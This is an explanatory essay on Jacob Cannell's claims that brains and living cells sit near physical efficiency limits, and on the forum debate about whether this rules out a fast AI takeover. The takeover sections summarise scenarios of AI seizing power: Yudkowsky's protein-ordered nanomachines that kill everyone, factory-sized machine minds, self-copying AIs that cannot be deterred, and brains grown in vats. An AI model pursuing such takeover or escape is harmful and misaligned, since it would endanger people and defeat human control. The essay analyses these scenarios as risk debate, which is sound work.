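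A naturally cold place does lower the limit, since no energy is needed to pump the heat to warmer surroundings. An Antarctic winter at −50 degrees Celsius would lower it by about a quarter. Deep space, at about 3 kelvin, would lower it a hundredfold, but a computer there could lose heat only by radiation, so Cannell's black-body formula would apply. At 30 kelvin, a square metre of surface radiates less than a twentieth of a watt.

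Jan Klaers, a physicist at the University of Twente, has proposed a way to get a little of this benefit in an ordinary computer. According to the university's *Clever timing for computers producing less heat*, he showed theoretically that timing operations to match changes in temperature could take a computer below Landauer's limit. Datacenter Forum's *New physics trick may make computers emit less heat in the future* explains that parts of a computer alternately warm and cool as it works, so it could erase bits in the cooler moments without refrigeration. The gain depends on the size of the temperature swings, and a dip from 300 to 290 kelvin lowers the limit by only 3 per cent.

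### Speed and memory on a fixed power supply

Nerve cells fire at most about a thousand times a second, and their fastest signals travel at about 100 metres a second. Computers run at about a billion cycles a second, and their signals travel at about half the speed of light. Both figures are roughly a million times higher than the brain's. In a brain or a computer, a signal can therefore travel 10 centimetres or so in one cycle, which Cannell took as a sign that both match their speed to their size.

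He calculated that an electronic computer running at the brain's very low voltages could still run at millions of cycles a second, so low voltage doesn't explain why the brain is slow. He attributed its slowness to energy, because if each cycle uses a fixed amount, power rises in proportion to speed. A brain-like machine that used 10 watts at 1 kilohertz (a thousand cycles a second) would use about 10 kilowatts at 1 megahertz and 10 megawatts at 1 gigahertz.

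On ten watts, a faster machine has less energy for each cycle, so it can use less memory in each one. The brain's synapses hold roughly 10¹⁵ bits, or about 100 terabytes. The table shows how much memory a machine could keep in constant use at each speed.

| Clock rate | Memory in use on 10 watts | Power to keep 100 terabytes in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kilohertz | 100 terabytes | 10 watts |
| 1 megahertz | 100 gigabytes | 10 kilowatts |
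| 1 gigahertz | 100 megabytes | 10 megawatts |

Cannell held that a large memory with a slow clock is fundamentally more powerful than a small memory with a fast one, partly because a learner has to store what it has observed. A human life lasts roughly 10⁹ seconds, so the brain can store about a million bits for each second of life. He estimated that the senses deliver information at about that rate after the best possible compression. He thought the match was probably not a coincidence, and noted that primates, whales and elephants had all evolved both large brains and lives of 40 years or more. But people don't keep anything like a full recording of what they have seen, so the match is weak evidence for how much memory an intelligent machine needs.

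Cannell concluded from this that a superintelligence on ordinary hardware couldn't think much faster than an artificial brain on equivalent hardware at the same clock rate. Wentworth pointed out that requiring the same clock rate rules out a difference in hardware speed by definition. Cannell answered that his point was about design. The brain does so much in each cycle, he argued, that a faster thinker would have to copy its wide, shallow circuits. He agreed that digital minds could think much faster than people. His claim is therefore about the limit on how much thinking a machine can do per cycle, and it depends on his less certain argument that the brain's circuits are close to optimal.

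### What more power would buy

A machine that thinks a thousand times faster uses a thousand times the power, but for a thousandth of the time. By Cannell's figures, the thinking a human does in a year would take about 88 kilowatt-hours at any clock rate, which costs about 9 dollars at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 1 megahertz, the machine would finish in less than nine hours.

Heat doesn't obviously prevent this. Cannell compared the heat per square metre from a 10-kilowatt brain to that of current GPUs, which engineers already cool. About 14 litres of water a minute, warming by 10 degrees, would carry the heat away, though getting that much water through a brain-sized block would be difficult. But the machine wouldn't have to be brain-sized. A signal at half the speed of light travels 150 metres in a millionth of a second, so the parts could be spread across a large building and still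 exchange signals in time. Longer links would use more power, but Cannell accepted that light is better for long distances. The 10-megawatt machine would be harder to spread out, because at a gigahertz a signal covers only 15 centimetres per cycle.

In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, one forum member agreed that the brain operates near maximum thermodynamic efficiency but thought this irrelevant to doom. He wrote that he worried about a computer that could do more than he could on 10 kilowatts or 10 megawatts, not one that matched him on 10 watts. Byrnes argued that even if an AI needed a thousand times the brain's power to match a person, its electricity would cost much less than his local minimum wage. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 10 kilowatts costs a dollar an hour.

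Cannell replied that the world produced less than 5 terawatts of power, enough to run at most 250 million such AIs at 20 kilowatts each. Elsewhere in the thread he assumed a kilowatt each, which would allow a few billion at human speed or a few million thinking a thousand times faster. A commenter asked whether millions of human-level AIs at that speed wouldn't be insanely transformative, since some scientists are already a hundred times more productive than others with the same kind of brain. Cannell agreed that they would be transformative.

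In 2023, Byrnes expected the world to run out of GPUs long before it ran out of power for them, and Cannell agreed that GPU production was by far the tightest limit. Slow memory access also means that a thousand GPUs able to run a thousand copies of a brain-sized model at once couldn't instead run one copy a thousand times faster. Cannell said that GPT models were far faster than people at absorbing text in training, but not at producing new thoughts. A very fast single mind would need hardware that keeps its memory next to its processors, as the brain does.

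## Whether nanotechnology could outdo living cells

An AI trying to take over within days can't wait for chip factories, so in Yudkowsky's scenario it uses strong nanotechnology to get better hardware and to kill people. Cannell answered that living cells are already nanomachines, and that no designer could build a replicator (a machine that copies itself) much more energy-efficient than a cell.

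Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of the scenario in June 2022, in a long list of reasons why AI is likely to kill everyone. His AI orders proteins from a laboratory, turns them into a microscopic factory, and has the factory build bacterium-sized machines out of a diamond-like material. The machines run on sunlight, copy themselves using elements from the air, and spread until they can kill everyone at once. He called this a lower bound, because he expected a superintelligence to think of something better. He said he usually chose nanotechnology as his example because people had already analysed in some detail what physics allows. In an essay for Time magazine in March 2023, he again suggested that an AI confined to the internet could use made-to-order proteins to develop a kind of manufacturing that no longer depended on biology.

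Some readers on the forum asked for a clear explanation of why he gave nanotechnology so much weight. One had seen several sceptics reject his whole argument about AI mainly because of his claims about nanotechnology.

### What Drexler proposed

The analysis Yudkowsky had in mind is mostly in Drexler's book *Nanosystems* (1992). In cells, molecules drift through water until they bump into the right enzyme. Drexler's machines would work in a vacuum, pressing reactive molecules into place one after another, as a factory robot places parts.

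Such machines need very stiff parts, because heat makes everything at that scale shake. If κ is the stiffness of an arm, meaning the force needed to push its tip a given distance, the tip typically strays by

√(kT/κ).

At room temperature, thermal motion would make an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre stray by 0.02 nanometres, about an eighth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. An arm a hundred times floppier would stray by 0.2 nanometres, more than that distance, and would often put its molecule in the wrong place. This is one reason Drexler wanted diamond-like materials rather than protein.

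Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Smalley argued that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, so a machine would need more "fingers" than could fit around them, and that atoms would stick to the fingers. Drexler replied in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. He said his machines would hold one reactive molecule and press it against the growing part, and he cited ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machines, as proof that molecular machines can build things. Smalley answered that ribosomes work in water, where most of the materials Drexler wanted could not be made. In 2006 a panel of the US National Research Council took neither side and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or thermodynamically efficient such manufacturing would be. Cannell's claim is a prediction about its thermodynamic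 efficiency.

Drexler's own views had also moved away from the "grey goo" scenario associated with him, in which self-copying machines consume everything around them. According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), he published a paper saying that large-scale molecular manufacturing doesn't need self-replicating machines, though the laws of physics permit runaway ones. In a comment on an article in the Journal of Nanobiotechnology, Drexler called the grey goo stories popular fantasies that had grown out of a few rather different statements in his 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*, and added that *Nanosystems* had made even those statements obsolete. So one can accept Drexler's factories without accepting Yudkowsky's free-living machines, which have to find their own energy and materials outdoors.

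### Cannell's claim about cells

In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell wrote that cells use close to the minimum energy to copy DNA and, in general, to rearrange matter. He considered energy the dominant constraint on any replicator, so he thought evolution had already reached the Pareto frontier. He wrote that no superintelligence would significantly improve on this "unless/until they can rewrite the laws of physics". He thought reversible computing wouldn't help because nanotechnology is a kind of robotics and has to use energy to change matter irreversibly.

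Cannell was mainly arguing against one route to foom. In the comments, he said he would be more inclined to agree with Yudkowsky if nanotechnology were feasible and could easily produce computers a million times more efficient than the brain. He thought it would probably take enormous effort and improve little on GPUs.

However, the energy a machine uses to build something is a poor guide to the energy the finished product uses. Chip factories are extremely wasteful compared with cells, but the chips they make add numbers far faster than a cell could. Even if no replicator could beat a bacterium at assembling molecules, a replicator might assemble a better computer than the brain. To rule that out, Cannell needed his separate argument about computation, which has the weaknesses already described, particularly on wires and 8-bit synapses. *Nanosystems* also describes computers made of sliding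 rods, and mechanical logic was one of the few approaches to reversible computing that Cannell thought at all promising.

### How close cells come to the limit

Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues (2017), in *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells*, worked out how far cells are from the least energy that copying and building require. They used a general form of the Landauer limit. If a process turns a system with entropy S₀ into one with entropy S₁, the least work it needs is

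kT (S₀ − S₁),

where entropy is the natural logarithm of the number of equally likely states.

A ribosome makes a protein by stringing together amino acids, of which there are 20 kinds. Each step narrows 20 possibilities to one, so adding an amino acid takes at least kT ln 20 of energy, or 0.077 electronvolts at 300 kelvin. DNA has four letters, so copying one letter takes at least kT ln 4, or 0.036 electronvolts. Cells power both jobs with ATP, which supplies about half an electronvolt per molecule.

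| | Adding one amino acid to a protein | Copying one letter of DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Least energy | 0.077 eV | 0.036 eV |
| ATP molecules the cell uses | 4 | 12 |
| Energy the cell uses | 2.0 eV | 5.9 eV |
| Ratio | 26 | 165 |

Protein-making comes within about one and a half orders of magnitude of the limit, while DNA copying, Cannell's example, is more than two away. DNA copying also accounts for much less of the cell's energy use. A bacterium with about 3 million proteins uses roughly a hundred times as much energy to assemble them as to copy its DNA.

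The ratios depend on what one counts. The calculation ignores the work of gathering molecules scattered through the cell. Kempes and colleagues tried a rough correction that treats every molecule as distinguishable from every other. It raises both minimums, so the cell uses about 16 times the minimum for each job. In the other direction, cells have to replace damaged proteins, and most of the protein the smallest bacteria make goes to repairs. If only the proteins that help them grow are counted, the smallest bacteria use more than ten times as much energy per amino acid as the largest.

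Cannell could reasonably object that these minimums assume unlimited time and ignore errors. By his own standard, a bit with error rate α needs an energy barrier of kT ln(1/α), all of which a conventional machine loses. Ribosomes make roughly one mistake in 10,000 amino acids, which implies 0.24 electronvolts per bit. An amino acid carries log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, so the minimum rises to about 1 electronvolt, and the ribosome uses twice that. Cells copy DNA with about one error in a billion letters, which implies about 1.1 electronvolts per letter, and they use five to six times that. So if Cannell's minimum is right, cells are close to it. But his minimum is an engineering estimate rather than a law of physics, and DaemonicSigil showed that erasing a bit can in principle use less energy.

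These results don't help Cannell's case about the brain. Kempes and colleagues contrast the ribosome with synapses, which according to an estimate they cite are 10⁵ to 10⁸ times worse than the Landauer limit. Yudkowsky's figure of half a million is within that range. He had also granted that one cellular machine, ATP synthase, may be almost perfectly efficient, so efficient ribosomes don't contradict what he had said about nerve cells.

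The other half of Cannell's claim, that cells rearrange matter using close to the minimum energy, is harder to test, because there is no fixed minimum energy for moving an object. A sphere of radius r moving at speed v through a fluid of viscosity η meets a drag of 6πηrv, so the energy lost over a given distance falls towards zero as the sphere slows down. If the transport protein kinesin pulls a sphere one micrometre wide through water at a micrometre a second, overcoming the drag takes about 0.0005 electronvolts per 8-nanometre step, about a thousandth of the energy supplied by the ATP that powers the step. The inside of a cell is much more viscous than water, which narrows the gap, and kinesin comes close to its maximum efficiency when it pulls against a strong load. Whether it is near the minimum therefore depends on the load and the speed, and Cannell did not specify either.

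One commenter pointed out that muscles are less efficient than steam engines. That is true of modern power stations, which turn around 40 per cent of their fuel's energy into work, compared with roughly 25 per cent for muscle. But the difference is less than a factor of two, so it doesn't contradict Cannell's claim that no replicator could be orders of magnitude better.

### Whether energy is the constraint that matters

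Even if Cannell is right that nanomachines can't save much energy, they might still outdo cells where energy isn't the limiting factor, and evidence from nature suggests that it often isn't. Kempes and colleagues note that larger bacteria use more power per gram than smaller ones and can reproduce faster as a result, but that bacteria turn food into new living matter less efficiently than more complex cells do. Evolution has kept both kinds, whereas the fast, wasteful ones should have lost if energy efficiency had always been dominant. The paper's calculations are consistent with a cell's fitness depending heavily on efficient protein-making, but they don't prove it, and evolution might conceivably have found a process closer to the thermodynamic limit.

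For Yudkowsky's solar-powered machines, collecting energy could matter more than using it efficiently. A cell the size of a typical bacterium contains about 3 × 10⁻¹³ grams of dry material, which stores roughly 6 × 10⁻⁹ joules of chemical energy. Any cell or machine that builds the same material from carbon dioxide and water has to supply at least that much energy, so Cannell's appeal to physics is sound on this point. Bright sunlight delivers about 10⁻⁹ watts to a square micrometre, so a machine with that collecting area would receive enough energy for one copy in about 6 seconds if it could use all of the light.

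Plants typically store about 1 per cent of the sunlight that falls on them, which would lengthen the 6 seconds to 10 minutes. Solar panels turn around 20 per cent into electricity. A replicator that stored sunlight that efficiently would need only 30 seconds, though converting electricity into chemical energy would lose some of the advantage. The possible gain over plants is therefore perhaps ten or twentyfold. That is much less than a millionfold, but a competitor that gathered ten times as much energy from the same ground would have a very large advantage over plants.

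Several commenters on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argued that Cannell had picked one measure out of many. The comparison of birds with jets applies to nanomachines as well as to brains. One commenter suggested counting physical tasks per second, or the number of brain-sized intelligences that a process can produce in a year, and thought the human body was nowhere near the limits on many such measures. Another pointed out that ordinary nuclear bombs are dangerous even though a theoretical antimatter bomb would be far more efficient. A machine that wastes energy can likewise be deadly if it can get enough of it.

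A third commenter explained why biology might miss good designs. Evolution can make a cheetah but could never make a rocket-powered car, because the half-built versions would be useless. Every part of an animal also has to grow from an embryo, maintain itself and run on the body's usual fuel. The same commenter added that nobody who knew only basic organic chemistry would have thought of DNA and enzymes, so there might be better molecular machinery that nobody has thought of yet, though this argument doesn't show that there is.

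Strength is the clearest advantage engineers could gain by using materials that cells don't. A protein is a chain with strong bonds along its length, but it keeps its folded shape mostly through much weaker attractions between its parts. In diamond, strong bonds run in every direction. A diamond-like machine would be harder to crush, and bacteria have no enzymes that could digest it, so it might escape the predators that keep natural microbes in check. But the same bonds make the material hard to build and repair. Enzymes rely on flexible parts and on reactions that work in water at body temperature, whereas the reactive molecules needed to build diamond would attack water and most of what a cell contains. Drexler proposes building in a vacuum, which is easier to maintain inside a factory than inside a microbe.

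When a commenter asked what his statements about biology were meant to show, Cannell held to the narrower claim that cells were near the Pareto frontier "in terms of thermodynamic efficiency as replicators and nanobots". The measurements make that plausible to within an order of magnitude or two. The broader conclusion, that nanotechnology offers an AI no shortcut, also assumes that energy constrains a replicator more than anything else does, and he asserted this without defending it in the post.

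### How quickly an AI could build it

Habryka thought the argument about efficiency left out what nanotechnology would do for an AI. You can't normally build new hardware in a few weeks, he wrote, but with Drexler's kind of nanotechnology you could build new factories that quickly, and the AI could then make a great many ordinary GPUs. With enough materials and power, a one-kilogram factory that copied itself once a day would become about a million tonnes of factories in 30 days. None of them would need to be more energy-efficient than a cell.

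Cannell's argument about research effort answers this better than thermodynamics does. He estimated that finding a new way to make much better computers would take, very roughly, as much intellectual work as people had already put into today's chip factories. An AI only slightly smarter than a person couldn't do decades of an industry's research in days unless it already had enormous computing power, which the new technology was supposed to provide. His estimate is a guess, as he acknowledged, and it assumes that the AI would need to repeat something like the industry's long series of experiments. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to work out most of the design by thought and computation, and the energy of a chemical bond can't settle which of them is right.

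A LessWrong post in April 2023 went through physical obstacles to grey goo and concluded that it was unlikely. The post defined nanobots as microscopic self-replicating machines that are superior to all living things because they work in some fundamentally different way. One reader answered that the post had shown only that grey goo is a hard problem. The obstacles weren't fundamental in the way that the speed of light is, he wrote, and people in the 1800s had produced similar "proofs" that heavier-than-air flight was impossible. He also thought that life is already an example of grey goo covering a planet.

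Life shows that self-copying machines can spread over the Earth using sunlight and common elements. But the author defines a nanobot as something better than life in some fundamental way, and bacteria are no evidence that such a thing is possible. They may even be slight evidence against it, since evolution has had billions of years to try alternatives, although it could only try those it could reach by small, useful steps. The flight comparison has a similar gap, because birds were evidence that heavy objects can fly but not that anything could fly faster than a bird, which engineers later proved.

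In July 2023, the organiser of the brain-efficiency contest wrote in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that he hoped to hold another contest on Yudkowsky's views on nanotechnology, and asked anyone interested to let him know.

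## Whether an AI takeover depends on beating the brain's efficiency

Some of Cannell's critics argued that the physics didn't matter, because an AI no more energy-efficient than a brain could still overpower people by using far more energy. Cannell accepted much of this, but answered that he was attacking one scenario, in which an AI slightly smarter than people multiplies its abilities within days on existing hardware.

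### A brain the size of a factory

In the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Habryka wrote that even if Cannell was right about the brain's efficiency, a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory and then easily outcompete or destroy humanity. Because people spend only a small part of their energy supply on running brains, a machine can grow by using more power, without packing its parts more tightly. Habryka estimated the room for growth at 10 to 30 orders of magnitude, and thought the output of one power station would probably be enough to overpower humanity.

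Cannell called this "wildly ridiculous" and asked him to show his work. The table compares several energy sources with a ten-watt brain. Its last column assumes each AI uses a kilowatt, the power Cannell expected early human-level AIs to need.

| Energy source | Power | Orders of magnitude above one brain | AIs it could run at a kilowatt each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large power station | 1 gigawatt | 8 | 1 million |
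| All the energy people use | about 20 terawatts | 12 | 20 billion |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth's surface | about 10¹⁷ watts | 16 | 100 trillion |
| The whole output of the Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ watts | 26 | 4 × 10²³ |

Habryka's upper figure is more than the Sun could supply, and his lower one is more than a single power station could. But eight orders of magnitude is still a hundred times the millionfold gain that Cannell had tried to rule out. The exaggeration doesn't undermine Habryka's main point that an AI can get more computing power without computing more efficiently.

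Cannell calculated that one gigawatt could supply about a million 2023 GPUs, 50 to 100 times as many as he thought had trained GPT-4. He estimated that Nvidia made fewer than 100,000 top GPUs a year, so Nvidia would have to grow about tenfold, and TSMC perhaps twofold, before anyone could build a data centre that size. It would probably cost more than 100 billion dollars, and the models it trained would cost proportionally more to run. He didn't think even 100,000 copies of such a model could easily overpower humanity.

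His estimate of Nvidia's annual GPU output varied. Elsewhere that spring he wrote "a few hundred thousand", and in another comment "well less than a million". Even at the highest of these figures, the data centre would have been more than a year away. This was a real obstacle, caused by a shortage of factories, as Habryka said. He thought that better algorithms and GPU production would determine how fast AI improved, and that energy limited neither.

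"A brain the size of a factory" could mean one enormous mind or a factory full of ordinary ones, and the two differ greatly in how much training they need. Another commenter worked out the cost of the single mind. According to the Chinchilla scaling laws, a rule of thumb for language models, a network with N connections learns best from an amount of data proportional to N. Training takes computation proportional to connections times data, so it grows as N². If a human-level AI takes 10²⁸ operations to train, one that is 10,000 times larger takes

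10²⁸ × (10⁴)² = 10³⁶ operations.

All the AI chips that Epoch AI counted, at a combined 2 × 10²² operations a second, would need about 1.6 million years for that training. If the larger mind could learn from the same data as the smaller one, training would take 10³² operations, or about 160 years on those chips. The commenter expected earlier AIs, smarter than people but not vastly so, to make human labour obsolete long before anyone trained a mind that large.

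A factory full of ordinary minds avoids this problem, because copying a trained network takes almost no computation. DirectedEvolution, a forum member who questioned Cannell at length, asked why he kept discussing the energy used in training when training GPT-4 had used about 1 per cent of a power station's output and running it would take much less. Cannell answered that running GPT-4 also took a lot of power, perhaps 10 kilowatts for a small number of copies, and that a human-level AI would probably have to keep learning as it worked. These demands increase the power the factory needs but don't rule it out.

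### Birds, aircraft and the choice of measure

Vaniver made a similar point in the comments on Cannell's 2022 post by comparing birds with jets. He wrote that any efficiency is a fraction, and that the brain could be as good as possible per unit of energy but very poor per unit of something else. He suggested that AI might be valuable because it allows a change of denominator. If petroleum makes calories cheap, for example, a less efficient aircraft can be the cheaper way to travel.

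The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had already generalized the comparison in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*. He argued that evolution typically makes things complex, mysterious and efficient, even where a simple and inefficient design would work almost as well, so the brain's efficiency is almost no evidence that a machine able to transform the economy will be hard to build.

Aircraft compare better with flying animals on energy efficiency than Vaniver assumed. AI Impacts (2020), a research group, rated flying animals and machines by distance times weight, divided by energy, and found that three long-distance fliers with quite different bodies had surprisingly similar scores. We can make a similar estimate for a jet. Carrying a kilogram for a kilometre takes 9,800 joules divided by the flier's glide ratio (how far it glides for each metre it drops) and by the efficiency of its engine or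 muscles. An airliner with a glide ratio of 18 and engines that are 35 per cent efficient needs about 1,600 joules. An albatross that flapped all the way, with a glide ratio of 20 and muscles that are 25 per cent efficient, would need about 2,000.

So the airliner is about as efficient as the bird for each kilogram it carries, but it flies about 15 times faster and uses about 12 times the power per kilogram. Both sides can use this comparison. The physics of wings limits birds and aircraft to similar energy efficiency, much as Cannell expected of brains and chips, but aircraft still outdid birds at nearly everything people wanted.

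In 2023 Kokotajlo told Cannell that the efficiency that mattered was something like an AI's performance on research and "world-takeover" tasks relative to the money and computing power it starts with. Cannell replied that this plainly depends on the lower-level measures he had analysed. It does, but it also depends on the price of chips and the quality of the software, and energy was a small part of the price.

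A commenter on the 2022 post raised a related objection. The commenter noted that the mathematician John von Neumann was far more productive than most of his contemporaries on much the same ten watts, and argued that the human brain's design must therefore leave a good deal of its potential unused. Cannell denied that von Neumann showed room for orders of magnitude of improvement. He had cited von Neumann only as someone whose brain had learned efficient circuits for arithmetic, a task evolution never selected for.

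### What a mind costs to run

Byrnes thought some of Cannell's energy arguments were wrong, particularly on wires, but he didn't think anything depended on them. His hypothetical machine, drawing a thousand times as much power as the brain, would use about a dollar's worth of electricity an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The machine's electricity would cost as much as the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour only if the machine used about 72 kilowatts, or 7,250 times the brain's power. Using 20 watts for the brain, as DaemonicSigil did, halves the ratio to about 3,600.

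| Power compared with the brain | Power | Electricity per hour | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 1 kilowatt | $0.10 | $876 |
| 1,000 times | 10 kilowatts | $1 | $8,760 |
| 10,000 times | 100 kilowatts | $10 | $87,600 |

Hardware costs more than electricity. In the 2022 discussion, Cannell estimated that an AI using a kilowatt would cost about $2,000 a year for power and cooling. Including GPU rental, the total would be $5,000 on his own company's market, or about $20,000 for the business-grade chips that large firms use. He inferred that AI would have little or no cost advantage over low-paid physical workers and perhaps a tenfold advantage over programmers and researchers. However, a computer can work all 8,760 hours of the year, so at $20,000 it would cost $2.28 an hour, less than a third of the minimum wage.

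Cannell added that if human-level AI existed, the price of GPUs would soar until factories caught up. Kokotajlo was unimpressed, and remarked that the price of uranium had probably gone up when people invented nuclear weapons. He considered $2,000 a year negligible, and concluded that energy wasn't a "taut constraint", meaning one that holds a project back. He compared energy efficiency to cheese efficiency, saying that an AI that consumed a billion kilograms of cheese a second would also be impractical, but that nobody designs AI around saving cheese.

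Cannell thought the comparison made no sense, because computation is organised energy and uses no cheese. But the two hardly disagreed on the numbers. Both thought that a machine a billion times less efficient than the brain would be useless, and that one a hundred or a thousand times less efficient would be fine. Cannell put the limit at about 10,000 times. At that point, as the last row of the table shows, the electricity alone costs as much as a well-paid worker.

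He thought an inefficient brain would handicap a robot much more than a data centre, because a robot has to carry its power supply. He also expected electricity to become a larger share of the cost of computing as chips stopped improving and owners kept them for longer. He thought energy would be a binding constraint on a superintelligence, but not on the first human-level AIs.

Byrnes argued that an AI might not need many minds to take over. Cannell had written in 2022 that Nvidia's 2021 output matched about 5 million brains in arithmetic capacity. Byrnes first used that number, then cut it to 5,000 because a brain-sized network needs the memory of about a thousand GPUs. He thought 5,000 would still be plenty, since Hitler and Stalin had each taken over a noticeable share of humanity with one brain.

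The cut may have been unnecessary, because according to Cannell a thousand GPUs with enough memory could run a thousand copies at once. The historical comparison is weaker, because Hitler and Stalin ruled through millions of people who obeyed them, and an AI would have to win its own followers or find machines to do the work.

Byrnes also suggested that an AI that mastered synthetic biology could do without chips by growing brains in vats. These brains could be far larger than a person could carry, cooled with nearly freezing liquid and connected to distant robots, though they would be no more efficient than human brains. Cannell objected that they would take too long to train, since the main advantage of silicon is speed. Byrnes granted that for most scenarios, but he was addressing the argument that an AI would never kill everyone because it would need people to make its chips. An AI that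 could grow brains and was prepared to wait decades would not need people for that.

### Whether the physics supports the conclusion

A commenter in the prize thread thought Cannell's background claims were too weak to support his view of foom. The commenter wanted Cannell to state the weakest claims that would support that view, instead of defending the strongest physical claims he could.

Wentworth made a similar complaint after their argument about cooling. He saw a pattern in which a claim of Cannell's became true once a missing qualifier was added, but the qualifier made it obvious that the claim couldn't support Cannell's big conclusions. For example, a superintelligence can't run a dense computer in a vacuum without cooling, but it would presumably build one with cooling.

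Cannell answered that nobody could conclusively prove or disprove foom, so the question was how much each claim should change one's confidence. He argued that if evolution had made the brain's hardware efficient, that was evidence against Yudkowsky's view of evolution as a clumsy designer. It also made large gains from nanotechnology less likely. Large software gains were less likely too, because evolution had been improving the brain's wiring and learning rules over the same period as its hardware.

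The inference from efficient hardware to efficient software bears most directly on an AI rewriting itself, but it's also the least secure. Evolution could only try circuits that slow and noisy nerve cells can run. Another critic pointed out that Cannell's software argument was narrower than his hardware argument, which at least tried to cover every possible device. Cannell showed that human vision uses close to the fewest possible steps, then moved to present-day AI systems without making a comparable case for general reasoning.

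Habryka pointed out a more basic problem. Cannell kept saying that he was criticising a foom on current hardware, but an AI can't change the energy efficiency of the chips it is already running on, so it was unclear how thermodynamics could bear on such a foom. Cannell replied that the thermodynamics was mostly relevant to nanotechnology. He eventually agreed that the main crux for a fast takeover seemed to be "the amount of slack in software and scaling laws", though only once everyone had accepted that nanotechnology offered no easy route to vastly better computers.

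This is a large concession, because the physics then rules out only one route. We can't tell from the energy cost of a bit whether an AI could quickly improve its own software.

DirectedEvolution reached a similar understanding by asking Cannell to confirm a summary of the efficiency arguments. According to the summary, the arguments concerned an AI that gained about six orders of magnitude in performance during training, on its existing hardware, and then struck before anyone noticed, not an AI merely 2 to 100 times as intelligent as people. Cannell largely agreed. DirectedEvolution concluded that anyone who proposed a sudden gain of more than two orders of magnitude on the training hardware should first answer Cannell's objections.

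*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* allows that an AI could still kill much of humanity with an engineered virus, but Cannell thought people would be hard to kill that way and excluded the scenario because it wasn't part of Yudkowsky's model. DirectedEvolution had never feared nanotechnology and worried instead about a malevolent AI that was only moderately clever but could copy itself across the world's computers. People deter terrorists largely by catching and punishing them, but such an AI wouldn't care if someone deleted some of its copies. Cannell replied that he was arguing specifically against a foom that ends in nanotechnology, so he only needed to refute the weakest steps in that scenario.

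A commenter who worked for Cannell also disagreed with him. The commenter accepted that the brain was very energy-efficient but thought efficiency was beside the point. A digital mind could have much faster signals than a brain and could also grow new long-distance connections, which an adult brain can't. He thought rapid self-improvement through software was possible and a risk to watch for.

Kokotajlo went furthest in accepting Cannell's premises. Cannell asked him to assume that Moore's law was over, that the brain was fully efficient, and that training a human-level AI took at least 10²⁴ operations. Kokotajlo thought those assumptions were roughly correct, but still expected an AI significantly better than the best people at every intellectual task within weeks of human-level AI. He thought brain efficiency would lower the limit on AI ability and slow progress a little. He rejected only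 the further assumption that no software improvement remained. Cannell replied that he might somewhat agree, depending on the definition of superintelligence, but that the strongest models would take months to train. He also expected most further gains to come from deeper skill in particular fields, which might need ever larger networks.

One reader concluded from the 2022 discussion that energy would limit a foom to the equivalent of about a billion human brains until the AI could build more power stations. This changed his view significantly, since he had imagined a foom running far past humanity's combined brainpower. He described the result as an intelligence on the scale of human civilisation, but much better coordinated. Another participant thought this was a bad understatement, like calling SpaceX a ninth-grade class with better coordination, and expected people to lose control well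 before an AI reached that scale. Cannell answered that schoolchildren differ from engineers mostly in knowledge, and that several organisations would have their own AIs.

The two sides agreed on more than the tone of the thread suggested. Both expected AI to surpass people and GPU production to hold it back before energy did. Cannell forecast human-level AI or an early superintelligence by 2030.

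### The bet on flops per dollar

Cannell was confident that chips were nearly finished improving. He relied on TSMC's published plans and on Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had declared Moore's law dead. Habryka pointed out that buyers care about arithmetic per dollar, and that the number of transistors on a chip matters only as one way to increase it. He saw no slowdown in arithmetic per dollar.

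Habryka offered to bet $1,000 at even odds that flops per dollar would double at least every three years for the next six. That means growth of 26 per cent a year and a fourfold gain by April 2029. He chose the slow threshold so that the bet wouldn't depend on a fast takeoff. Cannell said he might be up for it, but first wanted to agree on what counted as a flop, which GPUs to include, and how to calculate the price, preferably from a standard rental rate that included power.

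The evidence so far leans towards Habryka, who needed performance per dollar to rise by a factor of 1.6 in two years. Epoch AI's hardware data, which run to 2024, show it rising by about 30 per cent a year at a fixed precision, which would give a factor of 4.8 over six years. Comparisons between single chips are rough because Nvidia publishes no list prices. Press estimates for its H100, announced in 2022, ranged from about $25,000 to $40,000, and Huang said that the B200, announced in 2024, would cost $30,000 to $40,000. At those prices, the B200 does between 1.4 and 3 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the H100.

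Cannell sensibly insisted on definitions. Chips do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, and engineers have moved towards lower precision, so the definition of a flop can change the result by a factor of two. Rental rates have a different problem, because they rise with demand for AI even if the chips are getting better.

The technical specifications, which don't depend on prices, show what sort of progress this has been.

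| Nvidia chip | Announced | 16-bit operations per second | Power | Energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 0.31 × 10¹⁵ | 400 watts | 1.3 picojoules |
| H100 | 2022 | 0.99 × 10¹⁵ | 700 watts | 0.7 picojoules |
| B200 | 2024 | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 1,000 watts | 0.44 picojoules |

Speed rose sevenfold in four years. Better energy efficiency accounts for a factor of 2.9 and higher power for the other 2.5. Cannell had written that power was roughly doubling with each generation, which is slightly too high. The B200 also has two large pieces of silicon where the H100 has one, so each piece is only about 14 per cent faster than its predecessor. This supports what Cannell said about shrinking parts, but it also supports Habryka, because Nvidia kept improving the product by other means.

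### Chips and data centres since 2023

A data centre nearly as large as Cannell's hypothetical gigawatt one now exists. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks xAI's Colossus 2 first among those in operation in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. At Cannell's figure of one kilowatt per GPU, it would hold nearly a million GPUs. Current chips need closer to two kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, so the real number is probably nearer half a million.

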